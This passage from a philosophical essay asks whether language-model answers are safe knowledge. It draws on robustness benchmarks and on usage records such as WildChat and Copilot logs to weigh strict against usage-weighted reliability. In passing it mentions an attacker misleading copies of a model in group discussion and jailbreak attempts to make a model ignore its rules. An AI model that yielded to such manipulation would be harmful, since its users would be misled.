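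The asking rule gives different verdicts on different answers. A pupil who asks a chatbot who wrote *The Kraken Wakes* could not easily have sent a transcript in which three participants insist on the wrong author, so the collapse doesn't count against the answer she gets. Suppose instead that a copy joins a group discussion that is open to anyone. It hears honest participants, relies partly on what they say, and ends with the right answer. An attacker could easily have joined, so that case is close, and the copy would still have answered on the same basis, its knowledge and the discussion. With one attacker, nearly half of the copies went wrong. The copy's right answer is therefore unsafe, just as a traveller doesn't know her train time when half the timetables in the station are forged.

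### Whether the kinds of change go together

If answers that survive rewording also survived reordering, pasted email and misleading testimony, it would matter much less which prompts we counted as close. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison so far. Its benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems. Each of these 4,411 items comes in its original form and in versions that change the wording, format, surrounding context or language, for a total of 76,766 prompts. Twenty people checked that the versions kept the question and its answer, though each person checked a separate part.

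The experiments covered 16 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one example, a model correctly placed Acolman Municipality in Mexico but put it in Pakistan after the context changed. In another, a model correctly named Nickelodeon as the channel of the series *Zoey 101* but answered MTV in another language.

They also looked inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, from which it produces the answer. Shi and colleagues recorded these just before the first word of the answer and measured how far they moved when the prompt changed. Their measure for each item has three steps:

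1. Average the representations over all the versions of one kind, such as all the rewordings.
2. Remove the shift that this kind of change causes in every item alike. Translating any question moves its representation in a similar way, for instance, and such shared shifts made up over 93% of the squared movement.
3. Divide the distance that remains by the typical distance between two different items of the same type.

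A result of 1 would mean that the item had moved as far as the usual gap between two separate facts. With D as the typical result over the four kinds of change, the stability score is

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

so an item that doesn't move at all scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the movement grows.

Shi and colleagues tested whether stability predicts correctness, using the items that a model answered correctly in their original form. They computed the stability score from three of the four kinds of change and measured accuracy on the fourth. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the held-out kinds was 83.8% for the more stable items and 66.3% for the less stable ones. The more stable items had higher accuracy for every model and kind of change they show.

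So some answers hold up better than others across several kinds of change, and stability under one kind is partly related to stability under another. But the stable items still failed about one time in six, which is far too often for the strict version of safety. The stability score also adds little to what a tester can learn from outputs alone. Shi and colleagues measured how well they could rank answers that would fail above those that wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the same model, output features alone gave 0.715. Adding the stability score raised this to 0.717, and adding a measure of how well the distances between related items keep their order raised it to 0.733.

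The paper also reports that leaving out any one kind of change barely alters which items count as stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two scores in each comparison have three of the four kinds of change in common.

Zhang and colleagues measured the agreement more directly, though only among kinds of added text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by two different kinds had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Random variation in the runs accounts for only part of the disagreement, since the changes in two halves of the runs with nonsense had a correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00 on both benchmarks, so testers can't use one model's list of fragile questions for another.

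We can use such results to test whether prompts have one ordering from close to distant or several. If there were only one, and each right answer had a single breaking point on it, an answer that broke after a small change would also break after every larger one. This pattern should be easiest to find within a single kind of change, where "larger" has a plain meaning, but Zhang and colleagues found little sign of it there. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens of nonsense correlated at 0.59, but those of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. The questions disturbed by 10 tokens were mostly not the ones disturbed by 10,000.

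These results count against inferring which prompts are close from the models' behaviour, and against using one kind of change to stand in for the rest. An answer that stays correct across 200 rewordings may still fail at the end of a long chat, so a tester whose users have long chats has to test it there. A safety theorist can still prefer a single ordering, such as how easily the user could have sent each prompt, because where a model fails doesn't determine which prompts are close. The safety condition allows an answer to fail on a close prompt and be correct on a more distant one.

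## Real prompts, and whether use should set the weights

A tester's need to try her questions in long chats depends partly on how many of her users have long chats. If a prompt is close when the user could easily have sent it, records of what people send are evidence about which prompts are close. These records might also be used to set how much each prompt should count. The tolerant version of safety requires such weights, and testers have so far chosen them themselves.

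### Collections of real conversations

The largest public collection is WildChat. Its makers let people use OpenAI's GPT models for free through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and in return the users agreed to share their conversations. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the original version has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, 46% of them in English. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Researchers work with about 3.2 million conversations from it, not the 4.8 million its name suggests.

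*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has the newest conversations. It contains 142,808 that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude published through links between April 2023 and October 2025. These users were not volunteering for research, and people probably share conversations that went unusually well or badly. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of users' habits by Shengqi Zhu, Jeffrey Rzeszotarski and David Mimno, describes a third collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations with 25 models. They come from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. Some of those visitors were presumably testing the models instead of asking what they wanted to know.

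Companies can also study conversations that they never publish. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used Microsoft's 2024 records of its Bing Copilot chatbot. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September, 175,061 in all, and separately followed 11,905 users. Software removed personal details first, and the results are averages over more than 200 people. The records cover only the English-language interface, and the samples leave out anyone who had used Copilot in the first three months of the year. Hicke and Tomlinson also cite published studies by OpenAI and Anthropic of what people use ChatGPT and Claude for.

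Hicke and Tomlinson compared Copilot with WildChat and found large differences, even among people who used each service on ten days or fewer.

| Subject of conversation | Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A language model assigned the subjects, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gaps are wide. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, perhaps because people who visit Hugging Face already know a lot about AI. Later parts of WildChat-4.8M also contain huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. Programs probably sent these, so Hicke and Tomlinson ignored everything from September 2024 onwards. They warn against treating WildChat as a sample of typical use. Weights taken from it would reflect an unusually expert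 group of people and some software.

### What people send

Many real questions come after other text. Hicke and Tomlinson's daily samples contain 796,838 messages from users and the chatbot. If half of these are the users', about 56% of user messages follow an earlier exchange in the same conversation. The figure for the original WildChat is similar, at about 60%, since *An Empirical Study of Interaction Smells in Multi-Turn Human-LLM Collaborative Code Generation* (2026) reports over 2.5 million exchanges in a million conversations. People who reply to an answer often reply several times. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 98,007 English-language conversations from ShareChat and WildChat-4.8M that contained at least one reply, and the average was about five.

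These earlier exchanges are often relevant. For example, "And the second shortest?" makes no sense without the question before it. Researchers who want to study prompts one at a time have to check for this dependence. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), researchers read 100 conversations to see how many prompts depended on the rest of the conversation.

They also read the 200 longest WildChat prompts and 500 random ones. Most of the long ones were coding or writing requests with large blocks of pasted text, or attempts to make the model ignore its rules. The pasted text in coding and writing requests is normally the material the user wants the model to work on, unlike three pages of unrelated email above a question about planets.

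WildChat's prompts include ambiguous requests and messages that switch between languages, but each person's writing varies much less than the whole collection does. Zhu and his co-authors conclude that people settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the complexity of a Copilot user's messages rose by only 6% to 10% over time, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Records of all users therefore contain a wider range of prompts than one user could easily send.

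Typing errors are harder to count than exchanges, because a program has to distinguish a misspelling from a name, a line of code or a word in another language. A tester who wants to weight them would probably have to read a sample of her own users' prompts.

### How far the test variants resemble real prompts

In the rewording experiments, the model receives a single tidy question at the start of a conversation. Many people ask questions that way, but more than half of the messages in these records come later in a conversation. So among the experiments that add text, the one that adds a long chat is closest to ordinary use, and the one that adds nonsense is furthest from it.

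Changes to field names and separators resemble the templates that programs send more than anything in a chat. The records are little help with reordered options. Hicke and Tomlinson sort conversations into nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and none of them is answering a multiple-choice question. People who use a model to practise for exams must send such questions often, but a tester would have to find out how often from the service she is testing.

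Faghih and colleagues claim that their checked paraphrases give a "conservative lower bound on real-world linguistic variability", and infer that models are probably at least as unstable on real queries. The first claim is very plausible, because the paraphrases have no misspellings, language switches, earlier exchanges or pasted text.

The inference is less secure. If users send all the tested wordings and others too, strict accuracy on real prompts can't be higher than in the test. But nobody knows how often people use the wordings that GPT-4.1-mini wrote. The test's filter also removed near-copies of the original, such as those with a dropped word or an added "please", and these may be the most common variations.

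The share of real queries that a model gets wrong depends on how often people use the wordings on which it fails. GPT-4.1 received at least two different labels (right, wrong or not attempted) across the wordings of 21.0% of the TruthfulQA questions. The most common label differed from the original wording's label on only 9.1% of the questions. So on nearly 12%, the original label was still the most common but not the only one. The model's labels would vary less in real use than in the test if people rarely use the wordings that change the label, and more if people favour them.

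### Usage-weighted reliability

To take account of this, a tester can weight each prompt by how often users send it. Let w(x) be the usage weight of prompt x, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let c(x) be 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The usage-weighted reliability is

R = Σₓ w(x) × c(x)

The model that was right on 17 of 20 variants of the planet question might be used in two services. One is a general chat assistant, whose users mostly rephrase the question. The other is an exam tutor, whose pupils mostly copy multiple-choice questions from different exam papers. Each kind of variant has a total weight, divided equally among the prompts of that kind.

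| Kind of variant | Right answers | Weight in chat assistant | Contribution | Weight in exam tutor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 6 of 6 | 90% | 90.0 | 20% | 20.0 |
| Formatting changes | 4 of 4 | 8% | 8.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| Irrelevant context | 2 of 4 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 20% | 10.0 |
| Option reorderings | 5 of 6 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 50% | 41.7 |
| **Usage-weighted reliability** | | | **99.2%** | | **81.7%** |

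With a 90% threshold, the answer "Jupiter" passes in the chat assistant and fails in the exam tutor, even though the model answers each prompt the same way in both.

Only two kinds of variant cause mistakes, so we can write the result more simply. If a is the weight of irrelevant context and b is the weight of reordered options, then

R = 1 − a/2 − b/6

The answer passes as long as a/2 + b/6 is no more than 0.1, so the chat assistant would fail if about a fifth of the questions came after irrelevant text. Most of the earlier exchanges in the real records are probably about the same subject as the question, but it is plausible that a fifth are not.

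The table leaves out the original prompt. If the original has weight w₀, the result becomes w₀ + (1 − w₀)R, and the exam tutor's answer passes if at least 45.5% of pupils send the question in exactly its original form. In the app whose single button always sends the same text, w₀ is 1, so even a lucky guess scores 100%.

### Reasons to use the weights

Usage weights fit the idea that a close prompt is one that somebody could easily have sent. They also make the score less arbitrary. Without them, adding ten rewordings could raise the percentage from 85% to 90%. With them, the added rewordings would share the 90% or 20% of the weight that rewordings already have, and the score would stay the same.

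Engineers already judge reliability by conditions of use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, evidence, and a stated operating envelope. The envelope specifies conditions such as the intended users and the distribution of inputs, and the evidence is valid only while those conditions stay much the same. They also warn that a count of failures doesn't give a failure rate unless someone records how much people used the system. By this standard, the two scores for the planet question don't conflict, because they apply to different envelopes.

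The companies can use the scores to forecast errors. If each service receives a million versions of the planet question, the chat assistant will give about 8,000 wrong answers and the exam tutor about 183,000. A company deciding whether to release the model needs that forecast even if the scores don't measure knowledge.

But an operating envelope also includes hostile conditions, and Pan and colleagues recommend tests meant to bring out rare, severe failures. Engineers who follow this advice use the expected inputs to forecast how often a system will fail, but they don't conclude that a rare failure is unimportant. Their practice therefore supports using usage weights to forecast failures more than it supports using them to decide whether one answer is knowledge.

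### Reasons against

For Williamson, safety is modal, not probabilistic, so an error's rarity doesn't settle whether it could easily have happened. In the chat assistant, only about one version in 1,200 puts Saturn first. But a user who lists four planets could very easily have begun with Saturn, since nothing else in the world would have to be different.

Lottie concludes from the odds alone that her lottery ticket has lost. Her belief would also pass any threshold a tester is likely to set, though intuitively she doesn't know that the ticket has lost. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes that closeness handles such cases any better than probability does.

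Small risks still add up over a list of answers. If 100 answers each have a usage-weighted reliability of 99.2% and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right on prompts drawn at random from actual use is only about 45%. Williamson would say that a pupil who knows each of the 100 facts can know the whole list, since he accepts that in extreme cases people know truths that were objectively improbable.

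The model that always picks the third option is a harder case for usage weights. It fails only when the options are reordered. Prompts with reordered options make up half of the exam tutor's traffic but only 0.5% of the chat assistant's, so in the chat assistant this model scores at least 99.5%, higher than the model that seems to know something about planets.

Usage weights also make a pupil's knowledge depend on other customers. If the chat assistant's owner signed up thousands of schools, its traffic would come to resemble the exam tutor's, and a pupil whose own habits hadn't changed would no longer know which planet has the shortest day. Someone who drops a marble can know that it will land on the floor, and Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio similarly think this shouldn't depend on how many other people are dropping marbles.

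Other customers' prompts can deprive a person of knowledge only if she could easily have sent them herself, and judging by the records, people seem to keep to their own habits. A defender might reply that barn façades put up by strangers can also deprive her of knowledge, but they do so because she could easily have looked at one.

### The case of the faces

The proposal to judge reliability only over similar inputs gives another reason not to let use set the range. The gender classification systems were meant for everybody, but they were 99% accurate for white men and 65% accurate for the worst-served group. If we count successes over everybody a system is used on, its many errors on other faces lower the score for a white man's face too, although the system is dependable on faces like his.

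Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the faces belong to white men and half to the worst-served group. Overall accuracy is 82%, so no output passes a 90% threshold, including the outputs for white men. In an office where 95% of the faces belong to white men, overall accuracy is 97%, and every output passes, including those for people whom the system misclassifies a third of the time. The second error is worse because it hides the failures from the people they affect.

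The same thing happens with prompts. When the chat assistant correctly answers a question that comes with an irrelevant sentence, usage weights give the answer a score of 99.2%, though the model is right on only half of such prompts. A tester could use separate weights for people who send such prompts, but then she has to decide which people count as similar, which is the generality problem applied to users instead of processes.

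The proposal's defender also rejects setting the range by what designers intend instead of by observed use. Designers may be too ambitious or may underestimate a system. GPT-3's makers were surprised by how many tasks the language model could do, and it would be odd if users couldn't be justified in relying on it for those tasks just because nobody had planned them.

### Actual frequencies and propensities

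So far the weights have been shares of the prompts that people send, which leaves open the period over which to count them. *The reliability problem for reliabilism* (Frise 2017) traces this question to Alvin Goldman, the founder of reliabilism. Goldman wrote in 1979 that a reliable process's tendency to produce true beliefs could be either its actual long-run frequency of success or a propensity that also takes in merely possible uses. Usage weights can likewise be either the shares of prompts that people actually send or measures of how likely people are to send them.

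Measuring an actual frequency requires choosing a period. Frise considers several, such as everything up to now, a fixed stretch of time, or only the recent past and near future, and finds problems with all of them. The choice makes a practical difference for prompts. In WildChat, the share of conversations that asked for new text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% over the period that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, while the share that looked up a fact fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. Similarly, if a service received prompts like the chat assistant's in term time and an equal number like the exam tutor's in the exam season, the answer "Jupiter" would score 99.2% in term time, 81.7% in the exam season and 90.4% over the year.

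Frise objects that a single success or failure could then decide whether every belief from a process is justified. The exam tutor case comes close to this. If the model had answered correctly when Saturn came first, the score would have been exactly 90%, and the answer would have passed.

His other main objection is that the theory implies people can learn facts in impossible ways. Suppose a pupil is sure she has learned from the chat assistant which planet has the shortest day. She accepts that this requires a score of at least 90%, and she has read the test results. She can then deduce that a/2 + b/6 is no more than 0.1, which means that few other customers paste irrelevant text or reorder their options. But nobody can find out about strangers' habits by thinking about her own knowledge of astronomy.

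Propensities avoid some of these problems. A service has them on its first day, before anyone has sent a prompt, and a wording can be easy to send even if nobody has sent it. Propensities also fit the safety condition better, since "could easily have been false" is about possible cases.

But Frise argues that the same difficulty returns when we try to find out what the propensities are, because we have to estimate them from performance over some period. If we choose them to match our verdicts about which beliefs are justified, the match is no evidence for the theory. He concludes that we should resist any theory that makes justification depend on reliability. A tester can still treat the records as evidence of what people are likely to send, name the period they cover, and accept that her estimate is rough. The difficulty is much greater for someone who thinks the records determine who knows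 what.

### Letting use choose the prompts but not their weights

One compromise is to use real traffic to decide which prompts count as close, but ignore how common each one is once it is included. For example, a tester might include every kind of variant that makes up at least a certain share of the traffic.

| Smallest share that counts | Chat assistant | Exam tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 of 20 right | 17 of 20 right |
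| 1% | 12 of 14 right | 17 of 20 right |
| 5% | 10 of 10 right | 17 of 20 right |

The answer is unsafe in both services with either of the two lower cut-offs, under both the strict version and the 90% threshold. With the highest cut-off, it is safe in the chat assistant. The compromise therefore reduces the disagreement between the two services, but it makes the verdict depend on the cut-off.

The result also depends on how the tester groups the prompts. Irrelevant context makes up 1.5% of the chat assistant's traffic, but each of the four sentences makes up less than 0.4%, so a 1% cut-off includes irrelevant context as a category but excludes each sentence in it. If she counted exact texts in real records, almost every long prompt would be unique and fall below any cut-off.

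Counting how many times a prompt arrives, instead of its share of the traffic, doesn't help. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio find it natural to think that an event with a high chance of happening could easily happen. But this causes trouble in their example of dropped marbles, each of which has a tiny physical chance of passing through the floor. If enough people drop marbles, at least one will very likely pass through, so there is a close world in which one does and somebody's belief that hers will land is false. Similarly, if each user has one chance in a million of sending some strange prompt, a service with ten million users will almost certainly receive it. As the service grew, more and more prompts would count as close, until hardly any answer was safe.

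The compromise works better as a rule for including prompts than for excluding them. If a good share of people like this user send a kind of prompt, that is strong evidence that she could easily have sent it. A prompt that hardly anyone sends may still be close, such as one that lists the planets in a different order. The tester also needs some rare prompts to expose models that take shortcuts, such as always picking the third option. But the tester shouldn't include everything in the records. Attempts to make a model ignore its rules are common among the longest WildChat prompts, but a pupil with a homework question wouldn't send one.

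Once use has determined which prompts count as close, the strict version of safety needs nothing more. The tolerant version still needs weights, and weighting every prompt equally is also a choice. In a recent theory, risk depends on both the proportion of possible worlds in which the bad outcome happens and how close those worlds are. Pritchard's graded version ranks prompts by closeness alone, so its result for "Jupiter" doesn't depend on how many customers reorder their options.
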